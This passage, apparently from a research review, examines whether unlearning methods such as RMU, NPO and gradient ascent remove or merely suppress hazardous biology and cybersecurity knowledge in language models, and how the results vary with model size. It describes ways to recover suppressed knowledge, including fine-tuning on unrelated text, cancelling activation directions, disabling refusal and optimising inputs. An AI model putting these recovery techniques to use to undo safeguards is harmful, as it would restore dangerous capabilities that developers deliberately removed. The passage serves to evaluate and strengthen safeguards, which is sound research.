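With 1,000 retain-set examples, all three versions recovered fully. Łucki and colleagues had no never-trained reference, but the size of the RMU model's recovery partly makes up for this. It gained 31.7 points from ten examples, or about 400 more correct answers out of 1,273. Ten texts from outside the forget set can't have taught it 400 facts about hazardous biology. NPO held up better than RMU in these tests, but it had also lowered MMLU accuracy more, to 52.1% compared with RMU's 57.1%.

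Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) similarly used limited or loosely related data in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*. They trained Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B to unlearn hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge, then fine-tuned them on general public information about the subjects, which they had checked for direct answers to the test questions. The models answered 70 WMDP questions in their own words, and GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 10. In one set of runs on Zephyr-7B, the original model averaged 5.92. Unlearning with gradient ascent reduced the average to 1.67, and fine-tuning raised it back to 5.2. With NPO, the average fell to 1 and returned to 5.08 after fine-tuning.

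These ratings may overstate how much hazardous knowledge fine-tuning recovers. An unlearned model that produces gibberish gets a very low rating, and fine-tuning on almost any well-written text might make it fluent again, which could raise its rating without restoring the hazardous facts. Hu and colleagues' results for RMU also depended on the test format. Fine-tuning easily restored multiple-choice accuracy, but they could not effectively get the model to complete sentences.

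Their experiment with TOFU's invented authors avoids the fluency problem. They unlearned ten of these authors from Phi-1.5, a 1.3B-parameter model, then fine-tuned it on questions and answers that left out one book by each author. After light unlearning, the fine-tuned model produced the missing titles over 70% of the time. Heavier unlearning lowered this rate, as did fine-tuning for more than 40 steps.

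To explore why this happens, they had Llama-2-7B memorise lists of first names in which "Anthony" was sometimes followed by "Mark". After unlearning, the model never produced the pair. They then fine-tuned it on text that contained "Anthony" but never "Mark". If the pair had occurred seven times per list, the model produced it again in every test. With three occurrences it did so in 23% of tests, and with one it never did. Restoring one half of a strong association apparently restores the other, so fine-tuning on harmless facts may bring back the hazardous ones most closely tied to them.

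*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) disputes part of this. It re-examined such experiments and found that shared sentence structure matters more than a shared topic, which plays only a limited role. If this is right, text on an "unrelated" topic may still be related through its sentence structure, and a failed recovery may only mean that the fine-tuning text had the wrong structure.

Tests for suppressed knowledge can also give false positives. Phi-1.5 came out before the TOFU benchmark existed, so it can't have learned anything about its invented authors. But when Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on multiple-choice questions about some of these authors, its accuracy on questions about the others rose significantly. The questions evidently shared patterns that helped the model pick the right option.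 Without a model that never had the knowledge for comparison, a researcher could easily have mistaken this improvement for recovered knowledge.

### Fine-tuning on some facts and testing the rest

Deeb and Roger designed a test that deals with most of these problems. It starts with a set of independent facts, meaning that someone who knew all but one couldn't work out the last. They train the model to unlearn the whole set, then split the set at random into two parts, T and V. They fine-tune the unlearned model on T and measure its accuracy on V.

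Because the facts in T and V are independent, training on T can't teach the model anything about V. If the model gets V right after this training, the answers must have been in its weights. Unlearning was applied to T and V together, so if it only hid the facts, training the model to answer T again should also weaken whatever hides V. This makes the test stronger than fine-tuning on unrelated text, which may never affect the hiding mechanism. Researchers can also fine-tune on hundreds of facts for several passes without teaching the model the answers to V.

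WMDP contains near-duplicate questions and groups of questions that test the same skill, so Deeb and Roger filtered its 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions down to 785 to make the facts independent. They also used dates of twentieth-century events, questions from MMLU, and invented people with random birth years. In each experiment, T had 628 facts and V had 157. They ran each test with two different choices of V, which leaves a margin of error of up to about 5.5 percentage points.

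Most of the experiments used Llama 3 8B. Deeb and Roger tested gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, with settings that cost no more than 5% of the model's accuracy on the material it was supposed to keep. They measured success like this:

recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after training on T) / (accuracy on V of the original model after training on T)

Giving the original model the same training corrects for gains from practice with the question format. The recovery rate was at least 88% for all three methods on every set of facts from pretraining. This rate is not the share of lost knowledge that came back, because guessing alone gives 25% accuracy. If the original model scored 64%, a model with no knowledge would still have a recovery rate of about 39%, though that is far below 88%.

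For the invented birthdays, Deeb and Roger could compare unlearned models with a Llama model that had never seen the birthdays. After training on T, that model scored at most 31.2% on V, only a little above guessing. They then fine-tuned another copy on the birthdays and unlearned them. RMU again had a high recovery rate, but gradient difference and training on wrong answers had rates below 35%. Since the original model can't score above 100%, the models unlearned with those two methods scored below 35% on V. That is close to the score of the model that had never seen the birthdays, so by this one test the two methods came close to removing the knowledge.

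Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge from a brief round of fine-tuning is shallower than knowledge from pretraining, and so easier to remove. If so, benchmarks built on invented facts, such as TOFU, may make unlearning look more robust than it is for hazardous knowledge. The result was also surprisingly sensitive to small flaws in the data. An earlier version of the birthday data accidentally contained a few duplicate names, and the researchers could recover the information with that version. After they replaced the duplicates, they mostly couldn't recover it.

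They also checked whether the test could detect knowledge they knew was there. They taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned them by training only the second half, so the first half still contained the birthdays. They also trained the model to keep other birthdays, so it had to hide specific people's birthdays rather than birthdays in general. Unlearning lowered accuracy on the target birthdays to 35%, and training on T raised accuracy on V to 83%.

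The test can still miss suppressed knowledge. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, uncovering T might not uncover V. Deeb and Roger also acknowledge that the test doesn't suit general skills such as coding, because nobody can split a skill into independent facts. This seriously limits its use in cybersecurity, where much of the danger comes from skills.

### What later tests found

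Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, repeated the test on Llama-3.1-8B with filtered versions of the same data. Their results for RMU were:

| Facts | Original model | After RMU | After fine-tuning on T |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biology (WMDP) | 64.0% | 26.7% | 49.8% |
| Cybersecurity (WMDP) | 57.6% | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| Dates of events | 68.4% | 33.0% | 64.3% |

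About 90% of the lost accuracy came back for cybersecurity and for dates, but only about 62% for biology. RMU may have removed some of the biology knowledge, but it also cut the model's MMLU accuracy from 65.1% to 45.5%, so general damage could explain part of the shortfall. With Xiao and colleagues' own, more resistant method, biology accuracy rose only from 22.8% to 26.4%, so the test doesn't automatically produce a recovery.

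*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using 1,020 WMDP biology questions for fine-tuning and 255 for testing. None of the methods prevented relearning once the researchers tried enough learning rates. The results are less conclusive about where the relearned knowledge came from. The researchers fine-tuned until accuracy passed 60% or the model's general predictions got much worse, but the original model scored only 51% on the test questions. A model that passes 60% has therefore gained some ability that the original didn't show, perhaps from overlap between the fine-tuning and test questions.

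A small probing experiment in 2026, done as a short course project, examined six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which scored 73.2% on the WMDP biology questions before unlearning. One idea it tested was that unlearning hides knowledge behind the same mechanism that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. Only one version, a variant of RMU designed to withstand fine-tuning, allowed a clean test. Switching off the refusal mechanism cut that version's refusal rate from 98% to zero but didn't improve its biology accuracy.

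That could have looked like evidence of removal, but cancelling an activation direction linked to the forgotten subject raised the same version's score from 34.3% to 57.9%, and fine-tuning on school-level maths problems had almost the same effect. The knowledge was still there, and something other than refusal had been suppressing it. Two other versions, made with gradient difference and a variant of NPO, showed no confirmed recovery when the experimenter cancelled directions. A version trained to claim ignorance recovered only five to seven points under either procedure. These results are compatible with partial removal, but also with suppression that the procedures didn't reverse.

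It is hard to tell whether the gradient-difference version suppressed the biology knowledge or removed it. Maths fine-tuning raised the model's biology accuracy from 26.4% to 54.1%, but it also raised MMLU accuracy from 24.9% to 54.7%. The model had collapsed, and the maths training seems to have repaired it. Maths problems contain no biology, so much of the biology knowledge was probably still in the weights. However, a comparison with a model never trained on that biology would be needed to show how much a competent model could score by reasoning alone.

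Multiple-choice scores also overstated how much usable knowledge the models had recovered. When the experimenter had two of the recovered models explain their newly correct answers, only 40% to 47% of the explanations in a small sample supported the answer, and some contradicted it. Even for questions that these models had answered correctly all along, the figure was 60% to 63%, so part of the incoherence was a side effect of unlearning.

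### When suppression may be enough

All the fine-tuning tests assume that someone can change the weights, which users can't do if a company keeps the weights on its own computers and offers no fine-tuning. Li and colleagues had in mind a company that lets customers fine-tune a served model but applies RMU afterwards, so users still can't change the weights once the unlearning is done. Łucki and colleagues acknowledge that their tests used more access than RMU was meant to resist. Deeb and Roger concede that removal is a stronger property than safety strictly requires. For a served model, making the knowledge hard to reach may be enough, especially as the company can add safeguards outside the model.

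This is a reasonable defence of suppression, but it holds only if the knowledge stays hidden whatever users type. Łucki and colleagues also raised the RMU model's biology accuracy to 53.9% by changing only the input. They needed the weights to find an input that worked, and an ordinary user wouldn't have them. Still, the result shows that keeping the weights out of reach doesn't by itself make suppression secure. Examples in a prompt can also bring knowledge back. Deeb and Roger argue for aiming at removal because developers can't try every prompt and so tend to overestimate how well a model resists them.

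Fine-tuning services weaken the defence further. Hu and colleagues note that a customer could run their kind of relearning through such a service without seeing the weights. Applying the unlearning after each customer's fine-tuning would help, but the provider would have to repeat and check it for every customised model. The defence also lasts only as long as nobody steals or publishes the model's weights.

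If the goal is only to suppress knowledge, refusal training is a simpler alternative to unlearning. In Łucki and colleagues' tests on Zephyr-7B, fine-tuning on a handful of examples undid RMU slightly more completely than it undid refusal training, while NPO resisted better than both. Their version of refusal training left MMLU accuracy at 49.7%, and RMU reduced it far less. A company that serves its model without releasing the weights could reasonably choose RMU for that reason, but RMU would give very little protection to a developer who publishes the weights.

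## Forgetting scores in small and large models

The recovery tests in the previous section used models with 8B parameters or fewer. Scores taken right after unlearning cover models from 20M to 34B parameters, though only some of these scores concern hazardous knowledge. The scores can't distinguish removal from suppression, but they do show whether a method works at all on a larger model and how much general ability the model loses.

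### Hazardous knowledge at 7B and 34B

For the first release of WMDP, Li and colleagues ran the early version of RMU on both Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B. This version steered activations towards those of a novice. To find the direction, they took the activations for a prompt that called the model a novice in some topic and subtracted those for a prompt that called it an expert.

| Test | Zephyr-7B before | Zephyr-7B after | Yi-34B before | Yi-34B after |
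| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WMDP biology | 65.5% | 29.3% | 76.3% | 30.9% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 42.9% | 24.9% | 45.8% | 29.2% |
| MMLU | 58.5% | 57.0% | 72.9% | 69.0% |
| MT-Bench | 7.33 | 7.20 | 7.65 | 7.11 |

Yi-34B started with a higher biology score than Zephyr-7B but ended almost as close to the 25% expected from guessing. Both models lost nearly nine-tenths of their margin above that level. In cybersecurity, Zephyr-7B lost its whole margin, while Yi-34B lost only about four-fifths. Yi-34B's general performance also fell more, by 3.9 points on MMLU compared with 1.5 for Zephyr-7B, and by 0.54 on MT-Bench compared with 0.13. With only two models, differences this small could easily come from the choice of settings.

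Li and colleagues ran two more checks on both Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B. Each model's accuracy on the 122 withheld biology questions stayed close to its accuracy on the public ones, before and after unlearning. Linear probes trained on half of the WMDP questions and tested on the other half did only slightly better than guessing on either model. Researchers later recovered biology knowledge that RMU seemed to have removed from Zephyr-7B, so the probe result for Yi-34B is less reassuring than it once looked.

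### Four models from 1.3B to 34B

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, tried the final version of RMU on four models, mainly to have something to compare their own method with:

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-1.5 (1.3B) | 53.3% → 45.7% | 33.4% → 31.7% | 43.9% → 41.0% |
| Zephyr-7B | 64.5% → 40.9% | 44.5% → 30.4% | 60.8% → 42.4% |
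| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 70.8% → 46.9% | 47.2% → 28.3% | 63.1% → 57.2% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 51.2% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |

Wang and colleagues report that the original Llama model scored 47.2% on biology and 70.8% on cybersecurity. These figures are almost certainly reversed, because the 2026 course project measured 73.2% on biology for the same model. The table therefore swaps them.

Neither the forgetting nor the loss on MMLU rises or falls steadily with model size. In biology, RMU removed 27% of Phi-1.5's margin over guessing, 60% of Zephyr-7B's, 52% of Llama's and 48% of Yi-34B's. It lowered MMLU scores by 3 points on Phi-1.5, 18 on Zephyr-7B, 6 on Llama and 2 on Yi-34B. Wang and colleagues' method, UUE, adds small trainable modules to several middle layers and limits them to changes that barely affect the activations on retain-set text. It lowered biology accuracy further than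 RMU on all four models, but again with no steady trend by size. It removed 45% of the margin on Phi-1.5, 70% on Zephyr-7B, 86% on Llama and 60% on Yi-34B.

Scores from the same unlearning method can differ more between two research groups using the same model than between two model sizes. Li and colleagues' final version of RMU left Zephyr-7B with 31.2% in biology and 57.1% on MMLU. Wang and colleagues got 40.9% and 42.4%, which are both worse. On Yi-34B, Wang and colleagues' use of RMU left biology at 51.2%, about 20 points higher than Li and colleagues had reached with the early version. Wang and colleagues describe their MMLU measure as focused on subjects close to biosecurity and cybersecurity, which may explain part of the MMLU gap but can't explain the difference in biology scores.

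Their results for gradient difference differ between the two models, but the cause could be the training settings rather than model size. The method had little effect on Phi-1.5, leaving biology at 46.0% and MMLU at 39.1%. On Zephyr-7B, it brought both scores to within about two points of guessing, so the model had collapsed. Gradient difference might be more destructive at 7B, but a learning rate that was too low for Phi-1.5 and too high for Zephyr-7B would produce the same results. Gradient difference also raised Phi-1.5's cybersecurity score from 33.4% to 40.0%. Making text about cyberattacks less likely can't have taught the model about them, so the increase probably reflects a change in how it picks answer letters. Forgetting is hard to measure in small models when their scores are so close to guessing.

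The models in both tables also differ in much more than size. Microsoft trained Phi-1.5 largely on synthetic, textbook-style text, whereas Zephyr, Llama and Yi come from three other developers who used their own collections of mostly human writing. The models differ in number of layers, activation length and amount of chat training. RMU is sensitive to several of these differences, and with untuned settings it failed on a 32B model in an experiment described in the next section. The WMDP scores suggest that RMU-style methods can bring a 34B model close to guessing without much loss of general ability, but we can't tell from them whether this gets harder with size.

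### Qwen2.5 from 0.5B to 7B

Comparing models from a single family removes many of these differences, because one developer built them in much the same way. But the studies that do this measure forgetting of everyday facts or details about invented people, not hazardous knowledge.

Di Gennaro and colleagues used four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B and 7B parameters. They fine-tuned each one on all 200 of TOFU's invented authors and then made it unlearn 20 of them. They scored the answers with ROUGE-L, which measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the wording overlaps with the correct answer. They asked each question in its original form to test verbatim memory, and in reworded form to test whether the model knew the fact more generally.

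Before unlearning, both scores rose with the number of parameters N, roughly as a power of N:

- original questions: score ∝ N^0.269
- reworded questions: score ∝ N^0.111

By this fit, a model ten times larger scores about 1.9 times as high on the original questions (10^0.269) and 1.3 times as high on the reworded ones (10^0.111). Larger models therefore gained more in verbatim memory than in knowledge that survives rewording. The fit can't continue much further, because the 7B model already scored close to the maximum of 1 on the original questions.

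After unlearning, the differences in forgetting largely disappeared. Di Gennaro and colleagues used SimNPO and MASC, their own self-stopping method. In the table below, the scores before any TOFU training were measured, and the scores after unlearning come from curves they fitted across the four sizes.

| Score | 0.5B | 7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original questions, before any TOFU training | 0.20 | 0.43 |
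| Original questions, after SimNPO | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Original questions, after MASC | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Reworded questions, before any TOFU training | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Reworded questions, after SimNPO | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Reworded questions, after MASC | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Retained ability, after SimNPO | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| Retained ability, after MASC | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The models started from very different scores but ended at similar ones. If the 7B model began close to 1, the fit implies a starting score of about 0.5 for the 0.5B model. On that assumption, the 7B model's score fell by roughly 0.6 and the 0.5B model's by little more than 0.1. On this measure, the larger model did not retain more after unlearning, even though it had memorised more beforehand.

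A score of about 0.4 may also be as low as a competent model is likely to score. Answers about different authors share a lot of wording, so a model can match some of it without knowing the facts. When Di Gennaro and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B without the authors to be forgotten, it scored 0.40 on questions about those authors. Wang and colleagues got 0.43 to 0.44 from Phi-1.5 in the same kind of test. All the Qwen models probably finished near the score of a model that never learned the answers. Confirming this would require a model of each Qwen size trained without the forgotten authors, which the study doesn't have. The scores before any TOFU training are a poor substitute because those models hadn't learned the style of the answers either.

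Some of the similarity is unsurprising, because MASC trains every model until it passes the same test of forgetting. The models will then score about the same on a related test. But SimNPO has no such stopping rule, and its scores were just as flat across model sizes, so the rule can't be the whole explanation.

Wording overlap is also a coarse measure. TOFU includes a stricter statistical test that compares an unlearned model's preferences between true and false answers with those of a reference model trained without the authors. When Di Gennaro and colleagues applied it to Llama-2-7B, every unlearning method failed. The best average p-value was about 3 in 10 million, so the unlearned models were still easy to tell apart from the reference model. Two Qwen models with the same overlap score could differ considerably on such a test.

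Retained ability, TOFU's combined score for what the model should still be able to do, showed the clearest trend, rising by about half from the smallest model to the largest under both methods. The fits cover only ability after unlearning, so they don't show how much each model lost. Larger models might score higher because unlearning damages them less, but they also usually have more ability to begin with. Before unlearning, Wang and colleagues measured 0.52 for Phi-1.5 and 0.63 for Llama-2-7B on the same TOFU score.

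### Answers and biographies from 20M to 210M

Krishnan and colleagues used much smaller models and controlled everything the models learned. They trained four GPT-2-style models, with 20M, 50M, 124M and 210M parameters, from scratch on short biographies of 10,000 invented people. Each biography gave the person's birthday, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. The training data included every biography, but questions and answers about only half of the people. By the end of training, the models could answer about 80% of questions about the other half, which shows that they could extract facts from the biographies.

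The researchers then made the models unlearn one kind of fact, such as the employer, for some of these people. They trained only on questions and answers, not the biographies, so they could check the result in two ways. They could ask where Natalie Schneider worked, or give the model the start of her biography and see how it completed the sentence about her employer.

After GA, the 20M model's accuracy on the target questions fell below 20%. Its accuracy at completing the biographies held up better, especially for people whose biographies had appeared ten times as often in training. The model kept about 20 points more completion accuracy for this group than for people with rarer biographies, even though its accuracy on questions fell by about the same amount for both. Biography completion held up best in the models trained to reply "I don't know". They learned the reply, but their completion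 accuracy never dropped below 98%.

Larger models were better at withholding the answer to a question but kept more of the biography, so they showed more suppression and less removal. The same thing happened with SimNPO. Krishnan and colleagues conclude that information gets harder to erase completely as models grow.

The GA settings differed between the smaller and larger models, which weakens this conclusion. GA used a learning rate of 0.0002 and a retain weight of 20 for the two smaller models, and a learning rate of 0.00008 and a retain weight of 25 for the two larger ones. The larger models therefore took steps less than half as big and were pulled more strongly back towards their old behaviour, which could preserve biographies at any model size. Comparing 20M with 50M, or 124M with 210M, avoids the problem, but those pairs differ in size only by factors of 2.5 and 1.7.

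The evidence for the effect of repetition is stronger, because the researchers compared common and rare biographies in the same model with the same settings. They also found the effect in OLMo-7B, whose developers have published its training data. "China" and "Beijing" occur close together about 28 million times in that data, compared with about 44,000 times for "Aruba" and "Oranjestad". OLMo-7B forgot rare facts faster than common ones. Sometimes it stopped producing a common answer when asked but still classified the answer as true, and its performance on a true-or-false test stayed at 99% or more of the starting level.

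OLMo-7B's score on a shortened version of MMLU, a general test, didn't drop even when its free-form answers to ordinary questions had clearly got worse. A stable MMLU score for a large unlearned model, like Yi-34B's, may therefore not reflect all of the damage.

### Well-known facts from 1B to 8B

Borisiuk and colleagues measured the damage unlearning does to other knowledge, using real facts and Llama-3 models with 1B, 3B and 8B parameters. They sorted 11,600 questions by how often people view the subject's Wikipedia page. They fine-tuned each model on all the questions so that it could learn even the obscure facts. Then they made it unlearn either the most popular or the least popular 5%, 10% or 15%, and tested it on facts from the middle of the popularity range.

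After the 8B model unlearned the rarest 10% of facts with GA, its recall on the retain set was 87%. After it unlearned the most popular 10%, recall was 41%. The gap was wider for facts that shared a subject with the forgotten ones (84% and 32%) and narrower for facts that shared only an answer (77% and 56%). In the smaller models, the gap between unlearning rare and popular facts was small, and it widened with model size.

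The scores before any fine-tuning suggest why. Each figure is the overlap with the correct answer, for the most and least popular 15% of facts:

| Facts | 1B | 3B | 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rare | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Popular | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.54 |

The 1B model had learned few of the popular facts in pretraining, so it learned most of both groups in the same brief round of fine-tuning. The 8B model had already learned many of the popular facts in pretraining, where they became linked to much other knowledge. Unlearning popular facts therefore mostly meant undoing recent fine-tuning in the 1B model, but it also meant undoing pretraining in the 8B model. Size may matter here mainly because larger models start with more pretrained knowledge.

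Borisiuk and colleagues ran each experiment with a single random seed, which is a real weakness with GA because a different seed might shift the point at which the model collapses. The pattern also did not carry over to another model family. In Gemma 7B, GA lowered the score on the popular facts only from 0.91 to 0.85 and left the retain score unchanged at 0.50. RMU lowered the popular-facts score to 0.74, but the retain score also fell, to 0.32.

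The PURGE paper, which covers another unlearning method, also reports that larger models were harder to unlearn, in tests on models from 0.5B to 3B. "Harder" can mean that more of the target knowledge survives, as in Gemma, or that more of the other knowledge is lost, as in Llama. A developer would have to strengthen the unlearning in the first case and weaken it in the second.

### How these results fit together

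Di Gennaro and colleagues found equal forgetting at every size, and Krishnan and colleagues found less complete forgetting in larger models. Both can be right, because they tested the knowledge in different ways. In the first study, the Qwen models learned about the authors through questions and answers, unlearned that information in the same format, and were then tested with more questions. Rewording a question changes the test only a little. The two studies broadly agree on question answering, since Krishnan and colleagues also found that larger models stopped answering. The disagreement comes from biography completion, which the unlearning never trained on and the Qwen study didn't test.

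Suppose a small model ends up with 20% accuracy on questions and 50% on biographies, while a large one ends up with 20% and 80%. A researcher who tests only with questions will report that they forgot equally well, and will miss that the large model forgot less of the biographies. The two ranges of model size also don't overlap, so the biography effect might fade above 210M parameters. To find out, someone could teach the Qwen models about invented authors through prose, make them unlearn through questions, and then test them on both.

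The larger Qwen models had more general ability after unlearning, which also seems to conflict with the collateral damage in Llama-3-8B. But TOFU uses facts about fictional authors, and nothing else a model knows depends on them, whereas France's capital is connected to many other facts. A larger model may be able to forget an isolated fact with little damage to its other knowledge, yet suffer more damage than a smaller model when it forgets a central one.

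Hazardous knowledge probably includes both rare and widely repeated facts. A specialised laboratory method may appear in only a handful of papers, while the virology it relies on is in textbooks. RMU's damage to Zephyr-7B's knowledge of ordinary virology looks more like the effect of removing popular facts than of removing TOFU's invented authors. If this holds for larger models, TOFU results will understate how much unlearning hazardous biology damages a large model's other knowledge.

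### Why size might matter

Repetition is the best-supported explanation for why some facts are harder to unlearn than others. Krishnan and colleagues trained all their models on the same data, so repetition can explain an effect of size only if larger models learn more from each repetition. Borisiuk and colleagues' scores before fine-tuning are consistent with that. In the biography experiment, models of every size reached about 99% accuracy on the biographies, but they may still have differed in how well they knew them. Accuracy can't distinguish a model that gives the right employer a probability of 0.99 from one that gives it 0.9999, and the second model's probability has to fall further before it starts making mistakes.

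Researchers could test this explanation by comparing facts to which the small and large models assign equal probability before unlearning. If the large model then forgets these facts as thoroughly as the small one, its higher initial probabilities explain why it otherwise retains more. If it still retains more, something other than initial probability is involved.

Another possible explanation is that larger networks store the same fact in several places. A network might use one copy to answer questions and another to continue a biography, so unlearning through questions would disable only the first. This fits the biography results well, but none of these studies looked for separate copies. Researchers could do so by switching off parts of the network and counting how many must be off before the fact no longer appears in either test. If the explanation is right, that number should rise with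 model size.

Researchers could also create redundancy by training only part of the network at a time, as Deeb and Roger did with their invented birthdays. They could teach one group of facts to the first half of the layers and another group to each half in turn, then unlearn both groups with the same method. If the facts stored twice survive better, redundancy can make facts harder to unlearn even when model size is fixed.

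The remaining candidate explanation is spare capacity. It may let a larger model keep harmful and harmless knowledge further apart, in which case unlearning should do less damage. This would be consistent with the higher retained ability of the larger Qwen models. But a larger model could also use its spare capacity to learn a separate rule, such as "don't name this person's employer", without changing what it knows about the person. That would explain why the larger models in the biography experiment hid more information but lost less of it.

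That experiment confounds size with spare capacity, because all four models learned the same 10,000 people. The 20M model had 2,000 parameters per person and the 210M model had 21,000. Varying the number of people would separate the two explanations. If spare capacity is the cause, a 210M model that has learned 105,000 people, and so also has 2,000 parameters per person, should behave like the 20M model. If it still behaves like the original 210M model, the cause is more likely to be something else that comes with size, such as redundant storage.

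All three explanations assume that the effect of size is real, but the choice of settings could account for much of it. This is hard to judge because papers usually report one result per model, which is a single point on a trade-off between forgetting and damage. Researchers could try many settings at each size, plot the trade-off and compare how much each model forgets for the same loss of ability. This takes a lot of computing time for a 34B model but little for the smallest models, so a good start would be to rerun Krishnan and colleagues' 20M model with the learning rate and retain weight they used at 210M.

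## Whether larger models relearn faster from fine-tuning

A relearning test measures how much fine-tuning it takes to bring unlearned knowledge back. If larger models need less, a method that resists relearning for a while on a small model could fail almost immediately on a large one. In models of up to 1.8B parameters, RMU became weaker relative to filtering the training data as model size increased. It is less clear whether the larger models needed fewer fine-tuning tokens to relearn. A later test at 32B provided very little evidence because the unlearning hardly worked at that size.

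### Four ways to count fine-tuning

Researchers can run a relearning test with a fixed target or a fixed budget. With a fixed target, they choose a score and record how much fine-tuning a model needs to reach it, which measures speed directly. With a fixed budget, they give every model the same amount of fine-tuning and record the score each one reaches. This reveals differences in speed only if the fine-tuning ends before the models have all fully recovered, because after that their scores no longer show which ones relearned faster.

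The amount of fine-tuning also has several possible units. The simplest is the number of tokens the model trains on. Dividing that by the number of tokens in each update gives the number of steps. Compute, the total amount of arithmetic, is roughly:

compute ≈ 6 · (parameters) · (tokens)

Researchers also use the share of pretraining compute, which is the compute for fine-tuning divided by the compute for pretraining. The 6 and the number of parameters appear in both, so they cancel:

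share = (fine-tuning tokens) / (pretraining tokens)

The same result can look very different in these units. Suppose a 61M-parameter model and a 1.8B-parameter model each need exactly 10M tokens of fine-tuning to recover, at 40,960 tokens per step. Suppose also that the developer pretrained both on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for training the best model with a given amount of compute.

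| | 61M model | 1.8B model | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining tokens | 1.22B | 36B | 30 times more |
| Fine-tuning tokens | 10M | 10M | none |
| Fine-tuning steps | 244 | 244 | none |
| Fine-tuning compute (operations) | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ | 30 times more |
| Share of pretraining compute | 0.82% | 0.028% | 30 times less |

The two models need the same number of tokens and steps to relearn. The larger one needs 30 times as much compute, but relearning takes one-thirtieth as large a share of its pretraining.

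Tokens matter most to an attacker with very little text on the subject, and compute matters most to one with plenty of text but little money. The share compares the training needed to undo a safeguard with the training needed to build the model, so it helps show how much training an attacker avoids by starting from a published model. But it also falls when a developer pretrains for longer. If the 61M model had been pretrained on ten times as much text and still needed 10M tokens to relearn, its share would drop tenfold, even though its size and the attacker's work were unchanged.

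### RMU and filtered models from 61M to 1.8B

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, provide the most informative comparison across sizes. They trained models with 61M, 113M, 224M, 521M, 1B and 1.8B parameters from scratch on educational web pages, using the same basic design for all of them to avoid the differences between model families that complicate most comparisons by size. They used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge because they couldn't afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities.

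Each model size had an unfiltered baseline and three filtered models. Document filtering left out whole documents that a classifier labelled as medical. Token loss masking kept medical tokens in the input but did not train the model to predict them. Token removal also skipped this training, and it replaced the medical tokens with a placeholder. The study compared these models with RMU, using medical research papers as the forget set and books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, as the retain set.

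They then fine-tuned the models on medical papers until their loss on medical text matched that of the unfiltered model of the same size. They tried several learning rates and kept the one that reached the target in the fewest steps. The best rate varied about threefold between sizes, with no clear trend, so a single rate would have made some sizes look slower to relearn than they are.

Larger models needed a smaller share of their pretraining compute to catch up with the baseline under every method, and the share fell fastest for RMU. At 1.8B parameters, the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many tokens to catch up as the RMU model, the loss-masked model 3 times as many, and the token-removal model 13 times as many. Rathi and Radford report a tenfold gap between filtering and RMU in their introduction, but a 13-fold gap for token removal in their detailed results.

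The RMU model relearned faster, even though its unlearning looked much more thorough at the start. Its loss on medical text began about three times as high as the token-removal model's but dropped steeply within a couple of steps, while the filtered models improved gradually. This fits the idea that RMU keeps usable input from reaching the later layers but leaves their medical knowledge in place. The filtered models lack that knowledge and must learn most of it from the new text.

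### Whether larger models need fewer tokens

A falling share doesn't by itself mean that an attacker needs fewer tokens. The 1.8B model had about 30 times as much pretraining text as the 61M model, so the number of fine-tuning tokens falls only if the share falls by more than that:

| Fall in share from 61M to 1.8B | Fine-tuning tokens at 1.8B compared with 61M |
| --- | --- |
| 10-fold | 3 times as many |
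| 30-fold | the same |
| 100-fold | less than a third as many |

At 20 tokens per parameter, pretraining tokens grow in proportion to the number of parameters P, and pretraining compute C grows with P². If the share is proportional to C^(−b), the number of fine-tuning tokens is proportional to C^(1/2 − b). The dividing line is therefore b = 1/2, and fine-tuning tokens fall with model size only if b is greater than that.

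Rathi and Radford state their trend as a share and describe RMU's slope as substantially steeper than the others, which could mean a slope above or below 1/2. Their result is therefore compatible with an attacker needing fewer tokens for the 1.8B model than for the 61M model, about the same number, or more. The study does not show that larger unlearned models relearn from less text.

The 1.8B models also had to reach a lower loss than the 61M models, because each model had to match an unfiltered model of its own size, and larger unfiltered models predict medical text better. If the target for every model had been the unfiltered 61M model's loss, the larger models would have looked faster. The document-filtered 1.8B model probably wouldn't have needed any fine-tuning. Rathi and Radford estimate that, before fine-tuning, it predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained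 with 1/30 of its compute, and the unfiltered 61M model used only about 1/900 of that compute.

Matching the baseline of the same size shows when the safeguard has gone completely. A fixed level of ability is more relevant to misuse, because the help someone gets from a model depends on what it can do, not on how it compares with other models of its size. For hazardous knowledge, it would be useful to measure against both targets, since a large model could become dangerous well before it has fully recovered.

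Loss on medical papers is also an indirect measure of medical knowledge. The models had learned from web pages, so fine-tuning on research papers taught them how papers are written as well as what they contain. A model could match the baseline partly by learning the style and still know less medicine. The token counts may therefore underestimate the fine-tuning needed to restore the knowledge fully. Rathi and Radford gave medical exam questions to their 1.8B models after pretraining, but at smaller sizes even the unfiltered models scored too poorly for such questions to be informative.

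### Fast learning and leftover knowledge

A larger model may relearn faster because it learns any subject faster, or because unlearning left more knowledge in its weights. An attacker benefits either way, but only leftover knowledge means the unlearning method failed.

A never-trained reference separates the two. Take an unlearned model and a reference of the same size, fine-tune both on the same text, and count the tokens each needs to reach the same target. The ratio is:

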